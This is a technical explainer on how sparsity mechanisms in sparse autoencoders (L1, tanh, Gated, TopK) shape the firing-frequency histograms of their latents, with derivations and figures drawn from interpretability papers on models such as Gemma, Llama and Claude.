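# How the choice of sparsity mechanism shapes firing frequencies in sparse autoencoders

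## What a firing-frequency histogram measures

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it represents every token as a vector of up to several thousand numbers, called an activation. Single coordinates of that vector rarely match anything a person would recognise. SAEs rest on the working hypothesis that the model represents concepts as directions in the space of activations, that there are many more of these directions than coordinates, and that only a few of them matter on any one token. An SAE is meant to recover the directions from the activations alone. Each learned direction belongs to one hidden unit of the SAE, called a latent, which fires on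 a token when its value for that token is above zero.

How often each latent fires is one of the first things to check in a trained SAE. *Llama Scope* (2024), which presents 256 SAEs for Meta's model Llama-3.1-8B, uses firing frequency to diagnose training problems early. Latents that fire very often tend to be hard to interpret, and many latents that hardly fire can mean the sparsity constraint is too strict. The usual display is a histogram of firing frequencies over all the latents of one SAE. Some of what the histogram shows follows from arithmetic alone, and this has to be accounted for before the rest can be used as evidence.

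### The encoder, the decoder and the trade-off

Write $x$ for an activation with $n$ coordinates and $M$ for the width, the number of latents. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, the SAE computes

$$\pi(x) = W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}, \qquad f(x) = \sigma(\pi(x)), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

The first equation is the encoder's linear step. Each latent has its own row of $W_{enc}$, and its pre-activation $\pi_i(x)$ is the dot product of that row with $x$, plus a bias. The activation function $\sigma$ then sets most pre-activations to zero, and a latent fires when its value is still above zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's column of $W_{dec}$ and sums the results, so a latent at zero contributes nothing to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The width is much larger than $n$. For example, the *Llama Scope*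 SAEs have 32,768 or 131,072 latents for activations of 4,096 coordinates.

Training minimises a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)),$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, $S$ is a penalty on decompositions that use too much, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. The two aims conflict. For a given width and training method, a sparser SAE will usually reconstruct the activations less faithfully. Methods differ in where they put the pressure: an L1 penalty charges for the total size of the latents' values, TopK keeps only the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token, BatchTopK fixes the average number across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU gives every latent its own learned threshold.

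None of these basic rules refers to a latent's firing frequency. The loss depends on the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. If those are equal, the loss is the same whether one set of sixty latents fires on every token or a different sixty fire each time. The histogram is a by-product of training, which is why the choice of method can change it.

### Counting the firings two ways

Suppose someone runs a trained SAE over $N$ tokens and writes the result as a table, with one row per token and one column per latent. Put a 1 in each cell where the latent fires and a 0 everywhere else, and write $a_{ti}$ for the entry in row $t$ and column $i$. The sum of a row is L0, the number of latents active on that token. The average of a column is the latent's firing frequency, $p_i$. Adding up all the 1s by columns must give the same total as adding them up by rows, so

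$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{N} a_{ti} \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} L0_t \;=\; \text{mean } L0.$$

On any sample of tokens, the firing frequencies of an SAE's latents sum exactly to its mean L0, regardless of the training method or whether the latents fire independently.

The mean firing frequency is the mean L0 divided by the width, so an SAE with 131,072 latents and a mean L0 of 64 has a mean frequency of one token in 2,048, or about 0.05%. L0 and width don't determine how the frequencies are distributed around that mean. Every latent could fire on exactly one token in 2,048, or 64 latents could fire on every token while the other 131,008 never fire.

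The identity explains some differences between histograms. *Llama Scope* reports that the frequencies of its wider SAEs shift towards rarer firing, and notes that this is expected because both widths allow 50 active latents per token. Quadrupling the width at constant L0 cuts the mean frequency from 0.15% to 0.04%. The peak of the histogram need not move by the same factor (if all the extra latents were dead, the others could keep their frequencies), but some shift is almost automatic, so it is weak evidence that the wider SAE's latents are more specific.

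The same division gives very small mean frequencies for the largest SAEs. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 33.5 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token, so the mean frequency was below one token in 110,000. About 65% of the latents were dead, and excluding them raises the upper bound on the mean to about one token in 39,000.

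Low firing frequencies don't prove that an SAE is good. An infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token would have a mean firing frequency of zero. As *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) points out, it could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for each possible vector, but it would be of no interest.

### Reading the logarithmic axis

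Firing frequencies within one SAE can range from more than 10% of tokens to one token in several million, so histograms almost always plot the logarithm of frequency on the horizontal axis. The height of each bar is the number of latents in that frequency range, and the number of firings they produce is proportional to that height multiplied by their frequency. One latent that fires on 10% of tokens produces as many firings as 10,000 latents that each fire on 0.001%.

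A power law is a useful reference case. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) is a benchmark of synthetic activations in which every underlying feature has a known firing probability. By default, these probabilities fall with rank as $p_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, on the grounds that concept frequencies in natural data follow power laws. If $\alpha = 1$, each tenfold range of frequencies contains ten times as many features as the range above it, each firing a tenth as often, so every range contributes the same amount to mean L0. Rare features would dominate the histogram, even though the handful with frequencies between 10% and 100% would account for as many firings as the thousands between 0.01% and 0.1%.

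A trained SAE may not reproduce a curve like that even when the features behind the activations follow it. *SynthSAEBench* notes that very rare features are difficult to learn, while very frequent ones dominate the reconstruction loss. Training is therefore likely to affect both ends of the histogram.

The dense end of the histogram is easier to overlook than the sparse end because it contains few latents, but those latents can supply a large share of the firings. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs of width 131,072 on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and found that fewer than 0.06% of latents fired on more than 10% of tokens, even in the least sparse SAEs. At that width, 0.06% is at most 78 latents. If an SAE with a mean L0 of 64 had all 78, and each fired on just over 10% of tokens, together they would supply about 7.8 of the 64 firings on an average token, or 12%. If each fired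 on 30% of tokens, they would supply 23.4, or 37%. In a histogram whose tallest bar represents 10,000 latents and is ten centimetres high, a single bar containing all 78 would be less than a millimetre high.

For this reason, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also plot the count of latents on a logarithmic scale, which makes a small cluster of dense latents visible. But the areas of the bars are then no longer proportional to the numbers of latents, and a reader who forgets this will think the cluster is much bigger than it is.

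At a given L0, the frequencies have a fixed sum, so more firing by dense latents means less firing by the rest. In the example with 78 latents at 30%, the remaining 130,994 together account for 40.6 firings per token, and their mean frequency drops from 0.049% to 0.031%.

### Choices that alter the measurement

A latent's firing frequency depends on the text sample used to measure it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) computes each latent's activation probability separately for each language's corpus, since a latent specific to one language will fire often in that corpus and seldom in the others. For example, a latent that fired on 60% of French tokens and no others would be dense in a French sample. In an equal mixture of French and nine other languages, its frequency would be 6%, below the usual cut-off for a dense latent.

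Firing frequencies also depend on document length. *Llama Scope* trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, and mean L0 rose from 50 to 55 on documents of 8,192 tokens. It could rise because, after training, a fixed threshold replaces the rule that allowed exactly 50 latents per token. Since firing frequencies sum to mean L0, their sum also rose by 10%, even though the SAE was the same.

Papers do not always measure every frequency on the same sample of text. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) took the frequencies for one set of SAEs from Neuronpedia, a public website with data on SAE latents, and computed those for their own SAEs on 100 million tokens of the web-text corpus C4. Either sample is surely large enough to estimate the frequency of a latent that fires on a tenth of all tokens, though different mixes of text could shift individual values.

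Counting special tokens can sharply change the measured frequency of some latents. Many pipelines place a marker at the start of every document, and some latents may respond to little else. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, a latent that fires only on that marker has a frequency of about 0.1%, twice the mean in the example of 131,072 latents. If the marker is excluded from the count, the same latent's frequency is zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues exclude padding, start and end tokens from their statistics, while *Llama Scope* leaves the start and end markers out of the training data.

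Then there are the cut-offs. Most authors agree on 10% for dense latents, but they agree less about dead ones.

| Source | Dense latent | Dead or inactive latent | Share of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | above 10% of tokens (also counts those above 1%) | below one token in 10 million | under 0.06% dense |
| *Llama Scope* | above 10% | no firing in 100,000 tokens | targets: under 2% dense, about 10% inactive |
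| Templeton and colleagues | none given | no firing in 10 million tokens | 2%, 35% and 65% dead at widths of 1, 4 and 34 million |
| Gao and colleagues | none given | no firing in 10 million tokens | 7% dead at a width of 16 million; up to 90% in tests without countermeasures |

The 10% of latents that *Llama Scope* tolerates as inactive and the 7% that are dead in Gao and colleagues' SAE are different quantities. A latent that fires on average once per million tokens has about a 90% chance of not firing in 100,000 tokens. Over 10 million tokens, it should fire about ten times and would almost certainly count as alive.

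The sample size limits how low a frequency the histogram can measure. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured frequencies on 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, a little over 10 million tokens in all. A latent with a true frequency of one in 10 million should fire about once in that sample. If firings were independent, it would have about a 36% chance of never firing and about a 27% chance of firing two or more times. So of two latents with identical behaviour, one can count as dead and the other as alive. The cut-off for dead latents is at the limit of what the sample can measure, and the left edge of the histogram near that cut-off is mostly noise.

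Further to the right of the histogram, where latents fire more often, the estimates quickly become more precise. The relative error is roughly one over the square root of the number of firings, so if a latent fires on one in 100,000 tokens and has about a hundred firings in the sample, its estimated frequency is accurate to about 10%. This somewhat understates the error, because activations from the same document tend to be highly correlated. A latent for a rare subject may fire thirty times in one article and nowhere else, in which case the sample holds less information than its token count suggests.

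Latents that never fire can't be plotted on a logarithmic frequency axis, since zero has no logarithm. Rajamanoharan and colleagues leave them out of their histograms. Doing the same for an SAE like the largest one of Templeton and colleagues would omit almost two thirds of the latents, and a histogram of raw counts would not show that they were missing.

### One set of activations, several histograms

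SAEs with the same width and L0, measured on the same tokens, have the same mean firing frequency, but their histograms can have different shapes. In an informal update from June 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team compared several kinds of SAE, including a standard one with an L1 penalty and a Gated SAE, which uses a separate gate to decide which latents fire. These two had mean L0 values of 38 and 37, respectively, but the standard SAE had 360 latents that fired on more than 0.1% of tokens, while the Gated SAE had 4,998.

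The identity also limits how many firings these latents can supply. Only 13 of the standard SAE's 360 latents fired on more than 1% of tokens. Even if those 13 fired on every token and the other 347 fired on 1% of tokens, the group would supply at most 16.5 of the 38 firings per token. More than half of that SAE's firings must therefore have come from latents that fired on fewer than one token in a thousand. We can't conclude the same about the Gated SAE, because its 4,998 latents could account for all its firings. The team asked readers to treat the results as preliminary, and single runs can differ for many reasons, but a fourteenfold gap between the two latent counts at the same L0 is hard to attribute to chance.

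It is unclear how much of a measured histogram comes from the training method and how much from the activations. Sun and colleagues raise this question about dense latents, which could be a by-product of optimisation or could capture signals that are present on a large share of tokens. The same question applies to rare latents. A latent that fires three times in 10 million tokens may track an obscure concept, or training may have failed to put it to use.

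## The L1 penalty and shrinkage

Standard SAEs in 2023 and early 2024 relied only on an L1 penalty for sparsity. The penalty changes firing frequencies because it sets weak feature activations to zero and penalizes some ways of representing a model activation less than others.

### The loss and the decoder norms

The activation function in these SAEs is a ReLU, which returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. A latent therefore fires when its pre-activation is above zero, and its encoder bias acts as the threshold. With a bias of −0.2, the dot product of the encoder row with the activation has to exceed 0.2. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write the loss for this baseline as

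$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x).$$

The values $f_i$ are never negative, so their sum is the L1 norm. Researchers mostly care about L0, but L0 is a count that changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly.

Training can lower this loss without making the SAE any sparser. Halving a latent's encoder row and bias while doubling its decoder column halves that latent's penalty without changing any reconstruction or which inputs the latent fires on. Repeating this would bring the penalty close to zero. The usual fix is to keep every decoder column at length one.

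The April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) closes the loophole differently. It leaves the lengths free and weights each activation by the length of its decoder column $d_i$, so the penalty becomes

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert.$$

Doubling the column and halving the activation no longer changes the loss. The team thought the new penalty was the most important change to its training method since its 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity*. After training, the team multiplies each encoder row and bias by the length of the matching decoder column and divides the column by the same number, which gives an equivalent SAE with unit columns. This rescaling doesn't affect firing frequencies, because multiplying a pre-activation by a positive number doesn't change its sign. In both versions, the penalty on a firing is $\lambda$ times the length of the vector that the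 latent adds to the reconstruction, so the derivation below applies to both.

### Shrinkage in a single latent

Suppose a token contains one feature with true strength $a$, and a latent with a unit decoder column points exactly along it. If the latent takes the value $f$, the loss on that token is

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f.$$

The derivative with respect to $f$ is $-2(a-f) + \lambda$, which is zero at $f = a - \lambda/2$. Since $f$ can't be negative, the best value is

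$$f = \max(0,\; a - \lambda/2).$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$, a true strength of 1 becomes 0.8, and any strength below 0.2 becomes zero. A ReLU latent with a bias of −0.2 can produce exactly these values. This minimizes the loss, even though every nonzero activation is 0.2 too low. Wright and Sharkey (2024) call this shrinkage "feature suppression" in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, and note that the Lasso, a regression method that also uses an L1 penalty, shrinks its coefficients in the same way.

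The number of firings lost depends on how often the feature is weak. If its strengths follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the share below 0.2 is $1 - e^{-0.2}$, or about 18%. A latent for a feature present on 1% of tokens would then fire on 0.82% of them. If every latent lost the same share, the histogram would keep its shape and move left by less than a tenth of a decade on the logarithmic axis.

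In practice, features differ in strength. A latent loses 63% of its firings if its feature's strength follows an exponential distribution with mean 0.2, but only 4% if the mean is 5. If two such features were each present on 1% of tokens, their latents would fire on 0.37% and 0.96% of tokens. The firing frequency of an L1 latent therefore depends on how strong its feature is as well as how common it is.

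### Shrinkage in trained SAEs

Wright and Sharkey looked for shrinkage in Pythia-70m, a small open language model with six layers. They trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on each layer and compared the lengths of the reconstructions with those of the original activations. In five of the layers, the reconstructions were on average between 84% and 89% as long as the originals. In the last layer, the ratio was 99.5%.

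This ratio overstates shrinkage a little. As Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out, an unbiased SAE that reconstructs imperfectly also produces vectors that are too short on average. They use a different measure,

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x} \cdot x]},$$

where $1/\gamma$ is the single factor that would most improve the reconstructions if someone multiplied all of them by it. An unbiased SAE has $\gamma = 1$, and shrinkage makes $\gamma$ smaller. For one L1 SAE on layer 20 of Google's Gemma-7B, with a mean L0 of 10.4, $\gamma$ was 0.77, so its reconstructions should have been about 29% larger. With a smaller $\lambda$ and a mean L0 of 27.8, it was 0.88. Not every run follows this pattern. Some L1 SAEs in the same set had values above 1, one of them as high as 2.18, mostly in runs where fewer than a quarter of the latents were alive.

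A more direct test of shrinkage is to keep the set of active latents fixed and optimise their values. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, did this in a toy model that packs synthetic features into eight dimensions. Bal trained an L1 SAE and a TopK SAE, each with about four active latents per input, then froze the decoders and the set of active latents for each input and optimised only the sizes of the active values. In the L1 SAE, the values rose by 22.5% on average and the reconstruction error fell by 91.2%. In the TopK SAE, the error fell by 64.8%, but the average value barely changed (−0.05%). The consistent upward correction, which occurred only in the L1 SAE, is much better evidence of shrinkage than the drop in error, which occurred in both. This is one small experiment on synthetic data, but its result agrees with the derivation.

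Wright and Sharkey also tried to repair shrinkage after training. They gave each latent a scaling factor, froze the encoder, and trained the scaling factors and the decoder without the sparsity penalty. The reconstruction error fell by about 9%. Replacing the real activations with an SAE's reconstructions raises the language model's perplexity, and the repair undid 24% of that increase. Mean L0 didn't change, because with the encoder frozen, each latent fires on the same tokens as before. The repair therefore corrects the sizes of the remaining activations, but it doesn't change the frequency histogram or restore weak activations that had shrunk to zero.

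Training parts of the encoder as well quickly made the SAEs much less sparse. Without the L1 penalty, nothing discourages extra firings, which help the reconstruction.

### Frequency times size

Write $p_i$ for a latent's firing frequency and $m_i$ for its average value on the tokens where it fires. Its average contribution to the penalty is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[f_i] = \lambda\, p_i\, m_i.$$

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats the L1 penalty as a budget and defines a latent's share as its expected activation divided by the sum of expected activations over all latents. A latent that fires on 20% of tokens with an average value of 2 when active adds $0.4\lambda$ to the average loss. One that fires equally strongly on one token in 10,000 adds $0.0002\lambda$, or 2,000 times less. Latents that fire both often and strongly account for most of the penalty.

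It's tempting to conclude that this is why L1 SAEs have few dense latents, but the formula isn't enough by itself. Without the latent, the error on a token is $a^2$. With it, the error and the penalty together come to $\lambda a - \lambda^2/4$. The net saving per firing is the difference,

$$a^2 - \lambda a + \tfrac{\lambda^2}{4} = \left(a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2,$$

and the total saving also grows in proportion to frequency. An isolated dense latent is exactly as worthwhile per firing as an isolated rare one.

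The L1 penalty works against dense latents when the same activations can be represented with a smaller penalty. One way to do this is through the decoder bias, which adds a constant vector to every reconstruction and is not penalized. Suppose a latent fires on every token with values spread evenly between 1.5 and 2.5, so its average penalty is $2\lambda$. If the decoder bias supplies 1.5 units of that direction, the latent only needs values between 0 and 1, and its average penalty falls to $0.5\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, shrinkage then removes the values below 0.2, so the latent stops firing on a fifth of tokens. A penalty that only counted firings would give almost no reason to shift those 1.5 units into the bias.

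The L1 penalty also discourages several latents from sharing one direction. Two latents whose decoder columns each lie 60 degrees from a target direction, on opposite sides of it, can reconstruct a strength of 1 if both take the value 1, because their sideways parts cancel. The penalty is then $2\lambda$, compared with $\lambda$ for one aligned latent. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests this idea on GPT-2 by adding an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs, which normally have no penalty on activation size. Activations in GPT-2 have one dominant direction of variation, and a TopK SAE can reconstruct it equally well with one aligned latent or several partly aligned ones. With five random seeds at each of four penalty strengths, the penalty favoured the aligned latent and made SAEs from different seeds agree more closely. If the shared direction is present on most tokens, replacing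 several latents with one should also leave fewer dense latents, but the experiment measured agreement between seeds, not firing frequencies.

Frequency seems to matter for shrinkage in trained SAEs, even though the single-latent formula doesn't contain it. Wright and Sharkey measured the factor by which each latent grew when they retrained the decoder without the penalty. As predicted, weaker latents grew by larger factors (a correlation of −0.71 with the logarithm of strength). But more frequent latents also grew by larger factors, with a correlation of 0.79 that fell only to 0.65 after controlling for strength. They concluded that the penalty mainly suppresses latents with frequent but weak activations. They had predicted no relationship with frequency and didn't explain the one they found. My best guess is that interactions between latents, which the formula leaves out, matter here, but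 the correlations can't establish this.

### Weak firings and the single threshold

A ReLU latent's bias sets both the threshold for firing and the zero point for measuring a feature's strength. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate the problem this causes with a toy example. When a feature is absent, interference from other features gives the latent's direction a random value with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When the feature is present, the value has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. A threshold of 0 gives accurate strengths but lets the latent fire on half of the tokens where the feature is absent. A threshold of 1 lowers that share to 16%, but a true value of 2 then comes out as 1. Doubling the output corrects the average but exaggerates the variation, so 1.5 becomes 1 and 2.5 becomes 3.

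The authors set the feature to be present on half of all tokens to keep the example simple. The consequences for firing frequency are more serious if it's rare. For a feature present on 1% of tokens, the arithmetic gives:

| Threshold | Firing frequency | Share of true occurrences detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | nearly all |
| 1 | about 17% | 98% |
| 2 | about 2.8% | 50% |

Even at the highest threshold, the latent fires almost three times as often as the feature occurs, and most of those firings are false. The example assumes a lot of interference, and it comes with a warning that it is untested and "could be totally off". Still, it is a reason to doubt that a high firing frequency always means a common feature.

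An L1 penalty does little to suppress weak false firings. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a false firing of size 0.05 adds only 0.02 to the penalty, a twentieth of what a firing of size 1 adds. Both firings count equally in the histogram. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suspect that this weak penalty is why standard SAEs have so many faint activations, and they acknowledge that deleting these activations after training might close some of the gap between standard SAEs and their own.

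The penalty therefore only loosely determines the total number of firings. The April *Circuits Updates* describes a case where training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the reconstruction error and the L1 norm by less than 1%, while L0 fell by 30%. Firing frequencies sum to mean L0, so the total number of firings also fell by 30%, with hardly any effect on the loss. The mean frequency still rose by 40%, because half as many latents shared the remaining firings.

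Raising $\lambda$ removes the weakest firings first. When Anthropic raised it from 2 to 10 on a one-layer model, mean L0 fell by 80%, from 99.6 to 20.1, while the L1 norm fell by only 59%, from 17.2 to 7.1. The average size of a firing therefore roughly doubled, from 0.17 to 0.35, even though the higher penalty shrinks each firing more. In the exponential example, the average size of the surviving activations would have stayed the same. The real activations may include more weak values than an exponential distribution would, or the SAE may have learned different latents at the higher penalty.

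### Latents that never find a use

Early L1 SAEs also had a large cluster of latents at the rare end of the histogram. In the very wide SAEs from *Towards Monosemanticity*, most latents fired extremely rarely and had no obvious meaning. The February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* suggests that these latents never learned a useful decoder direction. Whenever one fires, it adds an unhelpful vector to the reconstruction, so both the error and the penalty push its value down until it hardly fires on anything. The ReLU is flat below zero, so a latent that isn't firing gets no gradient from this loss that could make it fire again.

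The decoder columns in the cluster looked random, which fits the account. The encoder rows were strikingly similar, which the team attributed to a quirk of its training setup rather than to a shared feature. The encoder could create an extra negative bias by putting weight on a few neurons with nearly constant values.

Wright and Sharkey found a similar split in their SAEs. When they ranked latents by firing frequency, the frequency dropped suddenly partway down the list in every layer but the last, and the latents below the drop were effectively dead. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats this kind of starvation and shrinkage as the two characteristic faults of training with an L1 penalty.

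An L1 penalty doesn't always produce many dead latents, though. Anthropic reported that with its April 2024 method, less than 1% of latents were dead by the end of training, without special measures to revive them. That method raises $\lambda$ gradually from zero over the first 5% of training, which probably gives latents time to find a useful direction before the full penalty applies. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the share of live latents in their Gemma-7B L1 SAEs ranged from under 1% to 99.9%, and they saw little pattern in which runs failed. Given that range, the height of the rare cluster reflects the details of a training run more than L1 penalties in general.

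### The tanh penalty

One way to reduce shrinkage is to stop charging more for activations that are already strong. Anthropic's February 2024 update tried replacing $\lambda f$ with

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bf).$$

This penalty rises with slope $A$ near zero, like an L1 penalty with $\lambda = A$, and levels off at $A/B$ for large $f$. With $A = 0.4$ and $B = 2$, a single latent with a true strength of 1 has an activation of about 0.985, compared with 0.8 under the L1 penalty. True strengths below 0.2 still give an activation of zero, because the slope at zero is the same.

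The new SAEs recovered more of the language model's performance at a given L0, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. The team traced the problem to a larger number of high-frequency latents, the most frequent of which fired on more than 10% of tokens. Varying $A$ and $B$ over a wide range didn't eliminate these latents, and neither did several small changes to the architecture.

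The team considered whether L1 penalties work partly because they also penalise strong activations. In the simplest version of this theory, dense latents persist because the total push towards zero is too weak. A large enough tanh penalty should then eliminate them, but it didn't.

The relative penalties on strong and weak firings may explain more than the penalty's overall strength. Under an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.4$, a firing of size 10 adds 4 to the loss. Under the tanh penalty above, it adds 0.2, about the same as a firing of size 1. The squared error that a firing can remove grows with the square of its strength, so a latent that is strong on many tokens can remove much more error than it adds in penalty. Increasing $A$ raises the penalty for all latents and leaves the strong ones with the same advantage over the rest. This is a conjecture, but it at least fits the failure to remove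 dense latents by increasing the penalty.

In June 2024, Anthropic partly revised its view of the tanh penalty. It had found dense latents in other SAEs with reduced shrinkage and concluded that such methods commonly produce them. These latents were a concern at high L0. In a TopK run with 100 active latents per token, dozens fired on more than one token in ten and seemed largely uninterpretable. At low L0, the latents of SAEs with reduced shrinkage were at least comparable in quality to those of standard SAEs. Anthropic therefore suggested that its tanh result might not have been as pathological as it had thought, at least for wide and very sparse SAEs. It inferred this from a comparison of TopK, Gated and standard SAEs, without new tanh runs. Elsewhere in the same update, it still cited the tanh penalty as an example of a change that improved metrics but made latents less interpretable.

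A related method called p-annealing starts from the L1 penalty and replaces $f$ with $f^p$, lowering $p$ towards zero during training. This makes the penalty on strong activations relatively smaller. At $p = 0.5$, a firing of size 4 gets twice the penalty of a firing of size 1, whereas under L1 it would get four times the penalty. Dead latents can remain a problem. In tests on the small model Pythia-160M, *Aligned Training* (2026) found that the share of live latents plateaued at about 73% with p-annealing alone.

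### The Gated SAE

The Gated SAE keeps the L1 penalty but applies it only to the decision to fire. Each latent has two pre-activations:

$$\pi_{gate}(x) = W_{gate}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{gate}, \qquad \pi_{mag}(x) = W_{mag}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{mag}.$$

The latent fires if its gate pre-activation is above zero, and its value then comes from the magnitude path:

$$\tilde{f}_i(x) = \mathbb{1}[\pi_{gate,i}(x) > 0]\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{mag,i}(x)).$$

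To save parameters, both paths use the same encoder direction for each latent and differ only in scale and bias. The threshold can now differ from the point from which strength is measured, which removes the conflict in the toy example.

Training needs an additional term. The gate's output is a step from 0 to 1, and no gradient passes through a step, so the reconstruction error can't teach the gate when to open. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore ask the positive gate pre-activations to reconstruct the activation as well:

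$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}(\tilde{f}(x)) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{gate,i}(x)) + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{frozen}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{gate}(x))) \rVert^2.$$

The first term trains the values that the SAE outputs, with no penalty on their size. The second makes the gate sparse, and the third makes it detect features useful for reconstruction. The third term uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the shrunken gate values don't affect the decoder's directions. Performance fell when this term also trained the decoder. Computing the third term adds about 50% to the compute for each training step.

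The measured shrinkage almost disappears in Gated SAEs. On layer 20 of Gemma-7B, a Gated SAE with a mean L0 of 10.0 had $\gamma = 1.003$, compared with 0.77 for an L1 SAE with a mean L0 of 10.4. When Gemma ran on the reconstructions, the Gated SAE recovered 96.7% of the model's performance and the L1 SAE recovered 91.9%, even though the L1 SAE had been given 50% more latents to compensate for needing less compute to train.

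Correcting the sizes of the firings doesn't restore the missing ones. For a single isolated latent, the second and third terms of the loss are the same trade-off as before, so the best gate value is again $\max(0, a - \lambda/2)$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a true strength of 1 is now recovered as 1, but strengths below 0.2 still produce no firing, and the exponential example still loses 18% of its firings. At the same $\lambda$, this latent would have the same firing frequency as under the L1 penalty.

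Any difference between the histograms must then come from the directions the SAE learns, from interactions between latents, or from the value of $\lambda$ that gives the desired L0. The directions seem to matter, because learning new scales and shifts for a trained L1 SAE's values, with its encoder and decoder directions frozen, fixed the shrinkage but produced only a small part of the Gated SAE's advantage in reconstruction.

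The Gated SAE's penalty also still depends on how strongly a latent fires. A latent's average contribution to the second term is $\lambda$ times its firing frequency times its average gate value when it fires, and the third term stops the gate values of strong features from becoming tiny. Frequent, strong latents therefore still incur a large penalty, unlike under the tanh penalty. Anthropic's June 2024 comparison is consistent with this. Only 8 of the Gated SAE's latents fired on more than 1% of tokens, against 13 in the standard SAE. With one run of each, the difference between 8 and 13 means little, but there was no sign of the surge in very frequent latents that had accompanied the tanh penalty.

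## TopK: a fixed number of active latents per token

TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty. The encoder computes every latent's pre-activation, keeps the $k$ largest on each token and sets the rest to zero. Training then minimises the reconstruction error alone. Gao and colleagues, who took the idea from a 2013 paper by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey, write this as

$$f(x) = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2.$$

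### A threshold that changes from token to token

Suppose $k = 3$ and the four largest pre-activations on a token are 5, 2, 0.9 and 0.8. The latent at 0.8 doesn't fire, but a latent at 0.8 would fire on another token where the third-largest pre-activation is 0.3. The threshold is the $k$-th largest pre-activation, so whether a latent fires depends on the other latents' pre-activations as well as its own, whereas whether a ReLU latent in an L1 SAE fires depends only on its own pre-activation.

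Most implementations also apply a ReLU, so a latent among the top $k$ stays at zero if its pre-activation is negative. Gao and colleagues found that this made no visible difference to training, because the $k$ largest values are almost always positive at reasonable values of $k$. At large $k$, however, the ReLU can leave fewer than $k$ latents active. In a few examples from Pythia-160M, *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) shows TopK SAEs with exactly $k$ active latents for $k$ from 20 to 320, but often fewer at $k = 640$. Mean L0, which equals the sum of the firing frequencies, is therefore at most $k$ and usually equal to it.

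### The cost of one more firing

When one more latent fires on a token, another has to stop. The cost is easiest to calculate if the decoder columns are at right angles and each latent's value equals the true strength of its feature. Every excluded feature then adds its squared strength to the reconstruction error. Take a feature of strength $a$ among the top $k$, and let $b$ be the strength of the strongest feature left out. Using the slot for the first feature instead of the second lowers the error by

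$$a^2 - b^2.$$

The effective penalty for using the slot is $b^2$, regardless of $a$. If $b = 0.5$, the penalty is 0.25 for a firing of size 1 or size 10. An L1 penalty would be ten times as large for the larger firing. The formula is only approximate for a trained SAE because its decoder columns overlap.

TopK avoids shrinkage because it has no penalty on the size of active latents. With a true strength $a$ and a value $f$, the loss is $(a - f)^2$, which is smallest at $f = a$. Gao and colleagues confirmed this by optimising the active values, a test that Bal later ran on a toy model. The optimisation raised the values on average in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs. It closed only part of the reconstruction gap between the two methods, so TopK must also have better directions or a better choice of active latents.

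TopK also removes many weak firings. In *Llama Scope*, switching from an L1 penalty to TopK cut mean L0 from about 150 to 50 with equal or better reconstruction. Gao and colleagues found indirect evidence that the lost firings were mostly spurious. They automatically described each latent with short token patterns. At a similar L0, the share of a latent's firings that these patterns accounted for was over 1.5 times as large for TopK as for ReLU.

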